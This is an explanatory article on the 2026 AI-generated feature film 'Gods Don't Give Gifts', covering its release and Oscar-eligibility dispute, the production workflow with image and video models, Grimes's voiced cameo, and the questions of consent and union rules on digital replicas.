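# Gods Don't Give Gifts: how an AI-generated feature film was made, cast, released and received

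## The film, its makers and its dates

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* is a 2026 science fiction anthology film. Zack London, an American illustrator who works online as Gossip Goblin, directed it, and the AI company Fable produced it. People wrote the script and spoke the lines, but every image came from generative video models, AI systems that produce moving images from a text description, often with reference pictures. The film opened in one Los Angeles theater on Friday, 4 December 2026, and its makers plan a wide US release on 22 January 2027. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) called the opening the first "major theatrical release" of a fully AI feature, a claim that depends largely on what counts as "major".

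The film runs 107 minutes. The Motion Picture Association, the US film industry's ratings body, rated it R, so viewers under 17 need a parent or adult guardian with them.

### Four stories in one future

AceShowbiz's *Zack London's Sci-Fi Horror Anthology 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'*, a short news item written with AI assistance, outlined the plot two months before the film opened. The film is set in a period called the Second Cycle of Humanity. People can move their consciousness from one body to another, they buy and sell memories, and death is no longer final. *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* (Cheng, 2026) described this as a future that has embraced transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including aging and death.

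Each of the four stories follows one character through this world:

- a scientist obsessed with the next stage of human evolution
- an android in search of a single warm memory
- a fighter caught in a rigged game
- a jaded aristocrat who wants to feel awe one last time

Two further figures connect the interrelated stories. An ancient, all-knowing AI provides the frame story, the outer narrative within which the others are told. A street preacher rages against technology for overwriting humanity. London wrote the screenplay with Jacob Batchelor.

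More of the setting came out with the casting of the musician Grimes. According to Takahashi (2026), in *Grimes will star in AI film coming to theaters*, she plays Zayinth Alda, a disaffected aristocrat whose uncle, Caen Halvorith, invented the Substrate Migration Protocol. In the philosophy of mind, a substrate is the physical stuff that a mind runs on, such as a brain, so the protocol is presumably how people in the film change bodies. Alda goes into the slums of East Cinder to see a dealer in "dreamspools". *Grimes is starring in an AI-generated movie*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), describes a clip in which she tears into the dealer and stalks off with a hulking, faceless guard.

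Alda may be the aristocrat in search of awe, but Popular AI calls her part a cameo, which fits a minor character better than the film's lead.

Most coverage calls the film dystopian, a word London accepts only up to a point. He told Takahashi that the stories follow people who use strange tools to satisfy very primal needs, and that they explore a growing disconnect between body and mind. There is no apocalyptic turning point or dramatic collapse, and life bumbles on despite the apparent horror. The plot outline fits this description. The android wants a memory and the aristocrat wants a feeling, and both wishes would make sense without a future setting, which changes how they can pursue them and the consequences they face.

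### Using AI to criticize AI

London told CBS News that the film is "fairly critical of technology and AI", as reported in Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). He also said, "We're well aware that we're using AI to kind of critique AI."

It is harder to judge from the outline how far the film's criticism of technology goes. The preacher rages against technology in the street, but the synopsis doesn't show whether the film takes him seriously or treats him as a crank. An AI frames the stories in which people come to harm. The inventions that drive the plot are body transfer and the trade in memories, neither of which is much like an image generator. The film could be severe about both without addressing many animators' complaint about how it was made. Fable's chief executive, Edward Saatchi, encouraged a more topical reading when he told Takahashi that the film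 is about the moment people are living through in 2026.

London says the film took a lot of human work. By his count, about 31 people worked on it.

### Zack London and Gossip Goblin

London had an audience well before he had a feature. When The Irish Times published *How AI Is Changing the Culture of Creativity* on 15 June 2024, he was 33 and had almost 500,000 followers online. He was then using the alias Gossip Goblin on Instagram, where he posted videos about Fredvog, a fictional adventurer he had invented. The newspaper reported that he had a reputation as a talented illustrator but was reluctant to call himself an artist, at least for the work that had made him known.

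In November 2026 the headline material above Cheng's article introduced London as "the AI artist" behind a YouTube channel, also called Gossip Goblin, and credited his following to AI-generated clips. Cheng placed him among YouTube creators who have turned an online audience into ticket sales, including Curry Barker, Kane Parsons and Mark Fischbach, better known as Markiplier. London's clips, unlike theirs, were AI-generated from the start, so his followers have already shown that they will watch such images. It is less clear whether they will pay to watch 107 minutes of them, and Cheng noted that younger audiences in particular have resisted even the idea of AI-generated films.

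The trailer's views give a rough sense of his reach in late 2026. In an article published on 5 November, Saatchi told Takahashi that the trailer had 16 million views across platforms and was among the five most viewed trailers of the year on the X account of Fandango, a ticket seller. The 16 million is the producer's own figure, and it can't be compared with the 2024 follower count to measure growth, because one person can account for many views.

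### Fable and Edward Saatchi

Fable, which some reports call Fable Studio or Fable Studios, describes its business as AI storytelling. It is both the film's producer and its distributor. Its earlier work includes an AI restoration of *The Magnificent Ambersons*, Orson Welles's 1942 drama, from which the studio RKO cut more than 40 minutes before release. London's film was made from a new script, with no lost original to recreate.

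Saatchi told Takahashi that he had worked with London for a long time before proposing a feature, and that he proposed it because the field had matured. He traces his interest to 2022, when he held what he calls the first AI film festival. He argued then that AI tools would become commodities, available to everyone on much the same terms, and that only artistic vision would distinguish one film from another.

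The argument explains why an AI company would build its first feature around a particular director, but it leaves out that London brought Fable an existing audience as well as his vision, and an audience is not a commodity either. If the film sells tickets in January, it will be hard to tell whether people came because of his vision or because they already followed him.

### From announcement to wide release

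The exact date of the first announcement is uncertain. News of a theatrical release was out by July 2026, when *Gossip Goblin's AI Film Gets a Theatrical Release*, an undated post on the software company MindStudio's blog, was already online. The opening date and the trailer were public by early October. On 12 October, in an article also titled *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, the awards writer Nick Spake (2026) relayed a *Variety* report that Fable would enter the film for the Oscar for best animated feature.

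| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| By July 2026 | News of a theatrical release is public | MindStudio |
| 7 October 2026 | AceShowbiz reports the 4 December opening; the trailer is already out | AceShowbiz |
| 12 October 2026 | Spake reports the planned Oscar entry | Spake |
| 5 November 2026 | Grimes joins the announced cast | Takahashi |
| 23 November 2026 | The Academy publishes its list of eligible animated features, without the film | Popular AI |
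| 4 December 2026 | The film opens to the public in Los Angeles | CBS News |
| 10 December 2026 | Planned end of the Los Angeles run | Popular AI |
| 22 January 2027 | Planned wide release | Popular AI |

The Grimes announcement and the Oscar ruling came in November, and the film opened to the public in December. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, left the film off its list because its animation committee found that the film did not meet the rules' definition of animation. London and Saatchi said they planned to appeal. Some people may have seen the film before December, because Fable's awards plans, as Spake described them, included advance screenings for Academy members. It is unclear whether any took place in November.

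Accounts of the December date also changed. In October, Spake described 4 December as the start of a general theatrical release, and as late as 5 November, Takahashi wrote that the film would open in "U.S. cinemas" that day. By 29 November, when Popular AI described the film's official site, the December dates were for a limited engagement in Los Angeles, with the wider release set for seven weeks later.

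## How the film was made, from script to finished shot

The crew of *Gods Don't Give Gifts* decided most of what happens in a shot before generating any of it. After London and Jacob Batchelor wrote the script, the crew prepared pictures showing how things should look, worked out the blocking (where the characters stand and move, and where the camera goes) and recorded the actors. The crew then wrote prompts, the instructions that tell a generative model what to make. They accepted or rejected the results, and an editor cut the accepted shots together with the voices, sound effects and music.

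That order comes from a making-of documentary, as reported by the trade site VFXwire and then by Popular AI. It is a good guide to who did what on the feature, but not to the software. The fullest account of the software is *Gossip Goblin's Crazy Workflow for Building Original Worlds (200M+ Views)*, an interview in which PJ takes London through his whole process for an earlier film, the 20-minute short *The Patchwright*. PJ writes a newsletter for people who make AI films and calls the short a masterpiece, so the interview is better evidence of what London does than of how well it works. London may also have changed some of his tools for the feature.

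### The script

Before writing the short film *The Patchwright*, London had spent 11 months making two or three episodes a week set in the same world, roughly 95 to 145 in total. By then he had tens of thousands of generated images, a cast of established characters, an alphabet and a language. PJ thinks people credit the tools with a huge amount that came from this material. A screenwriter normally describes a place and leaves a designer to work out what it looks like, but London could write scenes to fit pictures he already had.

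It is unclear how much of that stock went into the feature. The best-documented change to the feature's script is the part that London and Batchelor reworked for Grimes. This change required new designs, a recording session and more generated shots, whereas a late rewrite on a live-action film can require new sets, new costumes and more days of shooting. Dellinger (2026), in *Grimes Shows Off Her Acting Chops in New AI Movie*, wrote that the film seemed to have worked her in "with a couple of new prompts". That understates the labor, but Dellinger is right that nobody had to build anything.

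*The Patchwright* opens in a corporate penthouse, then descends aboard a ship to a street-level wet market, which sells fresh meat and fish. One shot shows the title character from behind as he walks through the market. The shot is ordinary and PJ lists what went into it, so it is a good example of how the later steps fit together. At the script stage, it is little more than a man crossing a market. The script doesn't need to specify what the stalls look like, how he walks or who else is there.

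### How a model turns noise into pictures

Almost every later step uses an image or video model. Most are diffusion models or close relatives, which learn to make pictures by learning to remove noise.

Training needs an enormous collection of pictures or clips with descriptions attached. The software takes a clip and mixes it with random noise, like the static on an untuned television. One common recipe for the mixture is:

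noisy clip = (1 − t) × clean clip + t × noise

Here t runs from 0, which leaves the clip untouched, to 1, which leaves only static. The model is a large neural network that takes the noisy clip, t and the description, and estimates the difference between the noise and the clean clip. The training software measures the error in this estimate and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce it, across a vast number of clips and every level of noise. When t is close to 1, almost nothing of the original clip remains, so the network can make a good estimate only if it has learned what clips with that kind of description tend to look like.

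Generation runs the process in reverse. The software starts from pure static, with t at 1, and gets an estimate from the network. It subtracts a small fraction of that estimate, which moves the static slightly toward a plausible clip, and repeats this, often a few dozen times, until t reaches 0. The early steps determine large features, such as where the light falls and where a figure stands, and the later ones fill in skin and cloth. No clean clip was hidden in the starting static, and different static produces a different clip from the same prompt.

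The prompt steers every step. A standard method has the network make two estimates, one with the prompt and one without it, and then exaggerates the difference between them:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

If w is 1, the software uses only the estimate made with the prompt. A higher w makes the picture match the prompt more closely, but the results vary less and tend toward the most typical version of what the prompt describes.

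Reference pictures can also steer the process. The software converts a picture into numbers that the network receives along with the noise and the text. In image-to-video, the picture serves as the opening frame, and the network generates the frames that follow. A video model processes all the frames of a clip together, which helps keep a coat the same color throughout that clip, but not across the many separate clips a film needs.

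### Visual references

For *The Patchwright*, London's team sorted its design work by altitude: penthouse, ship interior, midair city, street level, wet market. The team generated a separate round of images for each location in Midjourney, an image generator. It then used Nano Banana, Google's image model, to insert the characters into those backgrounds, which filmmakers call plates. "No image starts in nano banana," London told PJ, comparing its role to Photoshop's. He thinks Midjourney offers a wider range of odd colors and textures, while starting in Nano Banana is faster but gives more generic pictures.

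The main failure at this step is generic pictures, which are easy to miss because nothing in them looks wrong. A request for an interrogation room tends to produce a bare table and gray walls because most pictures of interrogation rooms have them. London's team rejected that and designed a circular room with no clear front or back and a structure on top overlooking it, then pieced together furniture from pictures of brutalist chairs. The team also avoided Japanese characters on its street signs, a cliché of science fiction cities, and created its own alphabet and a second script based on Burmese.

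London builds personal profile codes in Midjourney, rather than relying on clever wording, to get away from the defaults. These codes shift the output toward one user's taste, and he layers mood boards and style references on top. He preferred version 7 of Midjourney to the newer 8.1, which he considered sanitized. Developers often tune their models toward pictures that most users like, so a newer model isn't necessarily better for someone who wants strange images.

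The team imagined the market as a hazy, wet and makeshift mixture of Hong Kong, Bangkok and a Kowloon night market. It made separate references for color and light and built about 90% of the final color grade into the still images, although color and tone are normally adjusted near the end of a production. For each setting, the team first finished a handful of key pictures, which PJ calls hero shots, then used Nano Banana to fill in the views between them. A few hero shots were enough to work out how the light should change from the penthouse down to the street.

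The team generated separate close-ups, medium shots, wide shots and rear views of each character, including the man in the market, rather than putting them on a single master sheet. It also designed the man's tea kettle and a creature in formaldehyde for his shelf. Almost none of this exploration reached the final cut. PJ believes viewers sense the care anyway, which is possible but hard to test. A more practical benefit is that a detailed reference leaves less for the video model to fill in with something typical.

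### Blocking and the first frame

Alexandru Mihai, the feature's animation lead, says in the documentary that the crew decides the camera's path and the character's motive before generating anything, according to Popular AI. Planning the camera first is standard practice in animation. The motive is closer to what a director tells an actor, but with no actor on camera, the people who choose pictures and write instructions have to convey it.

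At this stage the filmmaker chooses how much of the staging to leave to the model. Some video tools accept several pictures of a character and work out continuity and camera movement automatically. London refused to use these tools on *The Patchwright*. According to MindStudio's post, London composes a single still, uses it as the first frame and has the model generate the movement from there. PJ describes the film as made "frame by frame", which is less clear because it sounds like traditional animation, with somebody drawing every frame. MindStudio sells AI software and drew on interviews that London gave elsewhere, but its description agrees with the rest of PJ's account.

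Starting from a single still image forces the team to decide where the camera is, what it can see and where everybody stands. It gives them much less control over the four seconds of motion that follow. The prompt influences the camera's movement and the character's gait, but the model generates them. PJ says that London wants to control 100% of what appears on screen, which fits the composition of a shot far better than its motion. PJ also thinks the harder route probably added a few months, which would be most of a four-month production.

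For the market shot, the team used Nano Banana to merge a rear view of the Patchwright, the market plate and a butcher from its stock of characters into one still image. The image had the shot's composition, color scheme and two characters, but no movement yet.

Failures at this stage tend to involve geometry. One scene in the short puts two men in the interrogation room for nine minutes, and the team needed hundreds of angles on it. When the team began, no model could reliably show a room from the opposite side with everything still in place, which a live-action crew could do by moving the camera. The team painted on the images by hand, drew arrows, labeled cables and returned the marked-up picture to Nano Banana with notes asking, for instance, to see again where a cable came out.

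### Recording the voices

The feature's voice actors include Ben Kersley, Sam Dale and Victor Tapia. The crew recorded the voice performance before writing the prompt. Animators have long worked in this order. Popular AI compares the process with Pixar's *Luca*, on which animators posed the characters to create their expressions and gestures during an argument.

Recording the actors first fixed the length, stresses and pauses of each line, so the crew could test the footage against them. If the crew had generated the pictures first, the actors would have had to fit their delivery to a mouth that was already moving, as dubbing actors do.

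London used actors rather than synthetic voices for every discernible line of *The Patchwright*. An American former opera singer and DJ plays the lead, as he did in the earlier shorts. The team found its actresses through a British casting website, and friends played most of the small parts. PJ considers synthetic speech from ElevenLabs acceptable when money is the main constraint, but says a real actor still gives a better performance. A flat reading is a serious failure in this kind of film because the voice is the only part of a character's performance that a person gives directly. The market shot needs no lip-syncing because the camera is behind the man's head.

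### Prompts, versions and rejections

Once the picture is composed and any dialogue is recorded, the crew writes the prompt and generates the shot. The crew of *The Patchwright* used Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, as the video model. London found that no other model came close to it for detail and control. For the market shot, the team gave Kling the composite picture and a prompt, and it generated the walk.

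The crew then watches the result and decides whether to keep it. On the feature, a small acting fault, such as a mistimed gesture or a glance in the wrong direction, could be enough for the crew to reject a version, even if the picture was otherwise flawless. After a rejection, the crew can run the same prompt again from new static, rewrite the prompt, or go back and change the first frame. Rerunning the prompt is easiest but depends on luck, because the new version may correct the glance but spoil the hands.

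Faces drift between shots because the model keeps no record of them. In conventional computer animation, every shot draws on the same file, which holds the character's three-dimensional shape, skin and joints. A generated character has no such file and exists only in pictures. Countless faces fit a description such as "a gaunt man of sixty", so text alone produces a different man each time. A reference picture narrows the possibilities a great deal, but it shows him from only one angle and in one light. When he turns his head, the model fills in the far side of his face with something likely, and may fill it in differently in the next clip. Errors can also build up if a crew starts each new clip from the last frame of the one before, because every small change in the face carries over and new ones are added.

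London's separate close-ups, wide shots and rear views reduce the drift because the team can start each shot from a picture that already has the right face at roughly the right angle. Viewers are less likely to notice a change in the market shot than in most others, because the back of a head and a coat have few details that would reveal it.

The acting is weak for related reasons. Training favors movement that is plausible for a description, and most descriptions of video leave out the details that make a performance, such as how an actor playing a liar might wait half a second too long before answering, or look at the door. A prompt can ask for hesitation, but words are a clumsy way to specify its exact length. Strong guidance toward the prompt also favors the typical, so a request for anger tends to produce stock anger. The model works on one short clip at a time, so it has no access to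 the earlier scene in which the character learned what he is now hiding, unless somebody writes the consequence into the prompt. Mihai's crew works out what a character wants beforehand, which matters because they otherwise couldn't tell whether a plausible glance was right for the scene.

London doesn't expect better instructions to solve all this. "AI is not going to behave the way you want," he told PJ, comparing it to wet clay, which people can learn to handle but never fully control. PJ concluded that the work consists of supplying good inputs and staying open to happy accidents, and that people used to a film set, where everything is intentional, will constantly resist working this way.

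London's team works around the limits of AI acting by relying on people for much of the performance. An actor supplies the delivery, the crew chooses gestures from the available versions, and the editor adjusts the timing. Character design can also help, whether or not London intends it to, because a character without a visible face doesn't need the right expression in a close-up. The feature has a faceless guard, and Grimes's character wears a mechanical-looking mask.

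However, this method gives the crew less direct control than an animator has. An animator who wants a character to look up on a certain word can move the eyes on that word, while London's crew has to ask for the look, wait for a version that has it, and cut around the word if none does. The result may be as good, but the crew can only choose from what the model produces.

### Editing

Razvan Ilinca edited the feature. When generated footage didn't fit the recorded voice, he recut the picture or the sound. Trimming the picture can remove the best part of a gesture, and shortening or lengthening the pauses in a recording alters the actor's timing, which was the most deliberate part of the shot. A third option is to generate the shot again.

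For some of the speaking performances in *The Patchwright*, London ran the clips from Kling through a Sync Labs tool that changes lip movements to match a recording. PJ calls the tool finicky. Someone first has to splice the clip and the audio until they almost line up, and the tool then extends the mouth movement a little. It won't fix a clip in which the character pauses in the wrong place.

London argued that the editor matters more here than on an ordinary film. A live-action director can watch a scene being played and correct it on the spot. On an AI film, he said, everything happens in silos, with "No set. No there there." His own crew was similarly scattered: when Grimes recorded her lines in Los Angeles, London took part from Stockholm, and the editor and sound engineer were in Romania. The edit may be the first place anyone can see whether two shots belong to the same scene. PJ calls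 a dedicated editor who knows how AI footage fails the most underrated hire on such a team.

The final color grade on the short needed little work because the team had built most of the look into the still images. It evened out differences between shots and strengthened some muted passages. London refused to use upscalers, programs that enlarge a picture and add detail, because he found that they oversharpen skin, smooth away fine texture and exaggerate existing faults. Softness is easier to see on a large theater screen, and it isn't clear whether he also avoided upscalers on the feature. He did add grain, the fine speckle of photographic film. Three years earlier he had used it to hide the flaws of AI images, but by the time of *The Patchwright* he used it because the images had become too clean and waxy.

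In the finished cut, the shot of the man in the market has a light grade and a layer of grain. He has to look as if he is in the same city as the people in the shots before and after his.

### Sound effects and music

Foley artist Marian Balan created some of the feature's sound effects. Foley means performing everyday sounds, such as footsteps and rustling cloth, in time with the picture. It suits generated footage well because each clip may have no sound, or sound that doesn't continue into the next. If the footsteps stay steady across three shots, the audience understands that the same man is still walking, even if his coat has changed slightly.

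On *The Patchwright*, London's team layered custom sound effects to bring out the grime of the setting, including the noises of the wet market, the clanking of the workshop and people walking over a bridge. The market shot, in which a man passes a butcher's stall, was generated without sound, so the effects had to suggest the crowd and the space beyond the frame.

The two films seem to differ in their music. For the short, London paid artists to score the key sections, and PJ describes a mix of composed music, AI music and custom effects. For the feature, London says humans made the music, according to Inquisitr. If he means all of it, he became stricter about AI music between the two films, while the technology was improving.

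### Human work and generated work

Human work and generated images are easy to tell apart in the finished film but harder to separate during production. On the short, at least, a still could start in Midjourney, go through Nano Banana several times, have arrows painted on it by hand during that process, and then become the first frame of a clip. A person made dozens of decisions about the picture, though the models generated its pixels.

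The team had less control over movement. In the market shot, it chose the man, the butcher, the stalls, the light and the camera position, and Kling generated the walk. The team could reject the walk, but nobody on it decided how the man's shoulders should roll. This is the largest difference between Mihai's crew and Pixar's animators, who also work to recorded voices but create the gestures themselves.

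London prefers to call the technology "a new form of CGI" (computer-generated imagery), which lets his team do things that would be "prohibitively expensive to do any other way". The comparison is reasonable economically. Studios adopted CGI partly to show things that no one could afford to build, and an anthology with androids, slums and floating cities would be hard to finance as an independent live-action film.

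The comparison with CGI is weaker as a description of the work. In CGI, artists build a scene out of shapes, materials and lights, and the computer calculates how it looks from the camera's position. If the director wants a lamp moved to the left, an artist can move it without changing anything else. A video model has no separate lamp to move. The crew can edit the first frame or change the prompt, but the new clip may also change how a character walks. CGI takes a lot of labor to set up but then allows exact changes, while generation quickly produces a finished-looking shot that the crew may spend days trying to correct.

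### Hours and cost

London rejects the idea that he got a movie by clicking a button. His crew of about 31 worked 60 hours a week for a year, by his account in Inquisitr, and those figures allow a rough calculation:

31 people × 60 hours × 52 weeks = 96,720 hours

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that everybody worked full time for the whole year without a week off, which is unlikely. If the 31 include the voice actors, some of them may have needed only a few days, and a Foley artist has little to do until there are pictures to work with. The total depends heavily on how many people worked all year. In an invented example where ten people did and the other 21 worked three months each, it would be 47,580 hours, about half the upper limit.

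Even so, the process does not appear to have been automatic. The upper limit is about 900 hours of work for each of the film's 107 minutes. If the average shot lasts four seconds, which is also an assumption, the film has about 1,600 shots, and each took an average of up to 60 hours of human work, from the script to the sound mix. Half the total hours would still mean 30 hours per shot.

The feature was made faster than the short, *The Patchwright*, which took four months for 20 minutes of film. That is five minutes a month, compared with nearly nine for the feature. A larger crew might explain the difference, as might newer image models, which needed less painting by hand.

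The film took few hours by the standards of conventional animation. Dellinger compared it with *Wildwood*, a stop-motion feature that he said took hundreds of artists nearly two decades. He gave no figure for hours, but even 200 people working 40 hours a week would work London's 96,720 hours in about 12 weeks, far less time than *Wildwood* took to produce.

The comparison favors London's film in some ways. Stop-motion is among the slowest ways to make a film, because animators move physical puppets a fraction at a time and photograph every position. The novel behind *Wildwood* came out in 2011, so "nearly two decades" overstates the time, and those years must include long stretches of development with few people working. A computer-animated feature would be a fairer comparison, though studios seldom publish the hours for those either.

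London's count may also leave out some labor. If the feature drew on images and designs from his earlier episodes, the hours spent making them came before the year he describes. The figure also excludes the work of the people whose pictures and films were used to train the models, a contentious issue in the industry.

Fable has not disclosed the budget, so outsiders can't check London's claim that any other method would have been prohibitively expensive. Labor was probably a large part of the budget. At an illustrative rate of $25 an hour, the upper limit of 96,720 hours would cost about $2.4 million. The fees for generating images and video are extra, and the crew generally has to pay for discarded versions too.

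## How Grimes's role was recorded and generated

The Canadian musician Grimes (Claire Boucher) plays a character who has her voice and a version of her face. She recorded the lines herself. The crew generated everything the audience sees, including the character's movements, and by all accounts did not film Grimes for the part.

### Zayinth Alda and the size of the part

Zayinth Alda is an aristocrat who goes to the slums of East Cinder to see a dealer in dreamspools, which are presumably recorded dreams or memories, since bodies and memories are both traded in the film. Fable's press release introduces her in one sentence full of invented names. It uses "NiiroCore" to describe her class without explaining whether that is a company, a place or a dynasty. Stereogum's *Of Course Grimes Is In The First AI Film To Screen* (2026) quoted the sentence and said it could not make sense of it.

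In the scene, Alda berates the dealer and leaves with her guard. mxdwn Movies' *AI-Generated Movie Includes Performance By Grimes* (2026) described Alda as pompous and "dressed in a skeletal fashion". Dellinger noted that the YouTuber Mike Majlak appears alongside Grimes. Every image in the film is generated, so his face on screen must be a likeness too, though the reports focus on Grimes's.

Grimes's part is a cameo, although several headlines say she stars in the film. Takahashi's headline has her starring, but his first sentence describes her as "part of the cast". Popular AI uses "starring" in its headline and "cameo" in its text, and Dellinger and mxdwn Movies both call the part a cameo. The press release fits that description, since Alda's only action in it is a single visit to one dealer.

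The larger billing probably comes from the marketing. According to AceShowbiz's *Grimes Voices Zayinth Alda in AI-Generated Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026), a digital billboard campaign in Times Square had begun to feature Grimes by early November. She is far better known than anyone else in the cast, so the marketers can feature her even though her scene is short.

### How she got the part

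According to Dellinger, who drew on a report in *Variety*, Grimes followed London on X and posted about her enthusiasm for his work, and London replied by asking whether she wanted to star in one of his projects. Judging by their time-based ID numbers, the two posts Dellinger links to were made about 15 minutes apart on 16 March 2026. mxdwn Movies reported instead that London approached her through mutual acquaintances. Both accounts could be true if the acquaintances arranged the booking after the exchange on X.

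Accounts also differ on where Grimes's character came from. London said in a press statement quoted by Takahashi that "we created the character of Zayinth Alda for her". Dellinger and Popular AI, both relying on *Variety*, wrote that the role already existed and that the filmmakers rewrote it around her. The second version is more detailed and fits the dates better. London says his crew worked on the film for a year, and the trailer was out by early October, so in March he probably already had a script with most of its roles. His statement may still be loosely true. If the script had an unnamed aristocrat who visits a dealer, and London and Batchelor then gave her a name and a new personality and face, he could reasonably say that they had created Alda for Grimes.

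The rewrite also removed the role's British accent, making Alda the only character in the film without one. Dellinger thought this broke the fictional world a little. With the accent, Grimes, a musician with little acting experience, would have had to sustain it through an angry scene. It would also have made her voice harder to recognize, defeating much of the purpose of casting her. mxdwn Movies calls the role her first appearance in a movie, though she had voiced a character in the 2020 video game *Cyberpunk 2077*.

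Grimes helped to design Alda's mechanical-looking mask, but it is unclear from the accounts how much she contributed. A mask is an unusual choice for a part that exists largely to show a famous face, though it leaves less of the face visible to change between shots.

### The recording session

Grimes recorded at home in Los Angeles. A session that began at 10 a.m. there would normally have begun at 7 p.m. for London, who was in Stockholm, and at 8 p.m. for the editor and sound engineer in Romania.

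Remote sessions like this are common in voice work. The director hears each take live and can ask for another, faster or angrier, while the engineer listens for noise and room sound. Having the editor there was especially useful on this film because he would later have to fit generated pictures to Grimes's recording. If he needed a longer pause before an insult, he could ask for it during the session.

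Grimes controlled the delivery of her lines. According to Popular AI, she could stretch a word, stress a syllable or cut a line short. The footage then had to match her delivery, so if she rushed a line, the crew needed a version of Alda who looked as if she was rushing it.

### What she performed and what the crew generated

Grimes performed her role with only her voice and let the filmmakers add a generated body. This fell between the two possibilities Stereogum raised, that someone who makes a cameo in an AI-generated movie has to perform in front of a camera, or only has to "sign off on it" while somebody types her name into a prompt.

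The filmmakers say Grimes's vocal performance is not AI-generated, AceShowbiz reported. They haven't given a comparable account of the pictures. The crew presumably started from reference pictures of Grimes, but the making-of documentary has no shot-by-shot account of Alda's movements, according to Popular AI, which asked who should get credit for the look Alda gives the dealer before she walks out. Grimes didn't give that look. A crew member may have asked for it in a prompt, or the model may have produced it without such a prompt and the crew may have liked it. London said in a statement that he can't wait for audiences to "see her performance", although Grimes didn't perform what they will see on screen.

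Ordinary voice acting also splits a role between people, but animators make the gestures, while London's crew could only select them. Alda is also meant to look like her actor, whereas most animated characters resemble theirs slightly or not at all.

Grimes supplied a voice and a face but no movement, whereas performance capture uses an actor's movement. In this technique, used for Gollum in the *Lord of the Rings* films, cameras and sensors record the actor's movements, and artists transfer them to a body that may look nothing like the actor's. Andy Serkis supplied Gollum's movement and voice but not his face.

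| Method | Voice | Appearance | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice acting in conventional animation | Actor | Designed by artists | Made by animators |
| Performance capture | Actor | Usually designed by artists | Actor, adjusted by animators |
| Grimes as Alda | Grimes | Based on Grimes, with a mask she helped design | Generated, then selected by the crew |
| Digital replica with a cloned voice | Generated to sound like the actor | Based on the actor | Generated |

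The last row is what many people imagine when they hear that a celebrity is in an AI film. A voice clone is a model trained on recordings of a particular person to reproduce their voice. With one kind, an operator types a new line and the software generates it in that person's voice, with timing and emphasis the person never chose. Another kind alters a recording of a different actor to sound like the target but keeps that actor's timing.

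A viewer might struggle to tell a good clone from a real recording in a scene this short, but the difference matters more to the performer. If London had rewritten one of Alda's lines after the session, he would have had to go back to Grimes, and she could have objected to the new line or asked for a fee. With a clone, he could have made the change without telling her. Grimes had already let other musicians use a clone of her singing voice, so she is an unlikely person to have insisted on the distinction.

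### Consent and pay

London and Grimes's spokesperson both said that Grimes authorized the use of her likeness without payment, according to Popular AI, which took their account from *Variety*. Since both sides agree, there is little reason to doubt it. Her permission distinguishes Alda from a deepfake that puts a recognizable person into a scene without their consent.

The statement concerns only her likeness. Popular AI points out that an actor could receive one fee for a voice session and another for the use of her face, and Grimes may have received only the first. She also got publicity, including the billboard, though an actor who needs the income might value that less.

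The rest of the agreement isn't public. Popular AI noted that public accounts don't establish what the filmmakers can do with her likeness outside this film, and asked whether an actor in her position would get another say, and another fee, if the producer wanted to use the face in a new scene or a sequel. It is also unclear whether she could reject finished shots, or whether the permission ever ends. These questions matter more for a generated character than for a filmed one, because the producer could use Alda's reference images to generate any number of new scenes, while a sequel to a filmed cameo would need the actor back. Grimes's recorded lines would be of little use in a sequel, so the filmmakers would still need her, another actor or a clone for the voice.

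California law may limit the effect of a vague permission. Since January 2025, the state has refused to enforce some contract terms that allow a digital replica to do work the person would otherwise have done in person. This rule applies only if the term lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union negotiating for them. Grimes is an established musician and probably had a lawyer, in which case the law wouldn't help her. The agreement also may not fall under California law.

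### The union's rules on replicas and synthetic performers

SAG-AFTRA, the union for US screen actors, reached its latest standard TV and theatrical agreement with the major producers in 2026. According to Popular AI, the agreement protects performers through one set of terms for digital replicas of identifiable people and another for synthetic performers, which look human but don't resemble anyone in particular.

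The distinction dates from the previous agreement, which ended the actors' strike of 2023 and was the first to include detailed AI terms. It recognized two kinds of digital replica:

- An employment-based replica is one that a producer makes with the performer's physical participation, for instance by scanning an actor hired for the film. The producer needed consent, based on a reasonably specific description of the intended use, and had to pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. Using the replica in another film required new consent and a new negotiation over pay.
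- An independently created replica is one that a producer makes from existing material, such as photographs or old films, without employing the performer in the role. The producer again needed consent, but the price was open to negotiation, with no fixed minimum.

Alda is hard to classify under those definitions. The first category is a poor fit because, as far as anyone has reported, Grimes only recorded her voice, and nobody scanned her face or body. The second assumed that the performer was not employed in the role, but Grimes voiced it. The drafters seem to have had in mind an actor who is either on set or not involved at all.

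The 2023 agreement required producers to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain before using a synthetic performer in place of a human actor. The best-known synthetic performer is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" from Particle6. CTV News' *Controversial AI actress Tilly Norwood lands her first starring role* reports that SAG-AFTRA and actors including Emily Blunt and Whoopi Goldberg condemned Norwood. Particle6 plans to put her in *Misaligned*, a comedy-drama about an AI that develops human desires.

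Most of the people on screen in London's film have faces that aren't meant to belong to anybody, like Norwood's and unlike Alda's. But actors such as Ben Kersley and Sam Dale voice them, and the 2023 definition of a synthetic performer excluded any character with a human voice. Under that definition, a producer could generate a whole cast of invented faces without notifying the union, as long as people spoke the lines. The 2026 agreement may have changed the details, and a change to this exclusion would be important because it covers the way London works.

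These rules bind only producers who sign the agreement, and it isn't clear that Fable did. Popular AI explained the rules for "covered productions" without saying that this film was one. Fable could have signed even though the likeness was unpaid, because the 2023 rules set no minimum price for an independently created replica. It could also have signed even though much of the crew worked in Europe, since an American producer can sign for a film it makes abroad.

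### Fable's prediction

Fable predicts in its production notes, as AceShowbiz summarized them, that animated films made with AI will increasingly pair a person's likeness with their own spoken performance, and that audiences will see actors, athletes and musicians in such parts. gen-ai.news' *Grimes is going to star in an AI movie* (2026) attributed the same prediction to a Fable press release. Both reports therefore rely on the company that made the film and would profit from making others like it.

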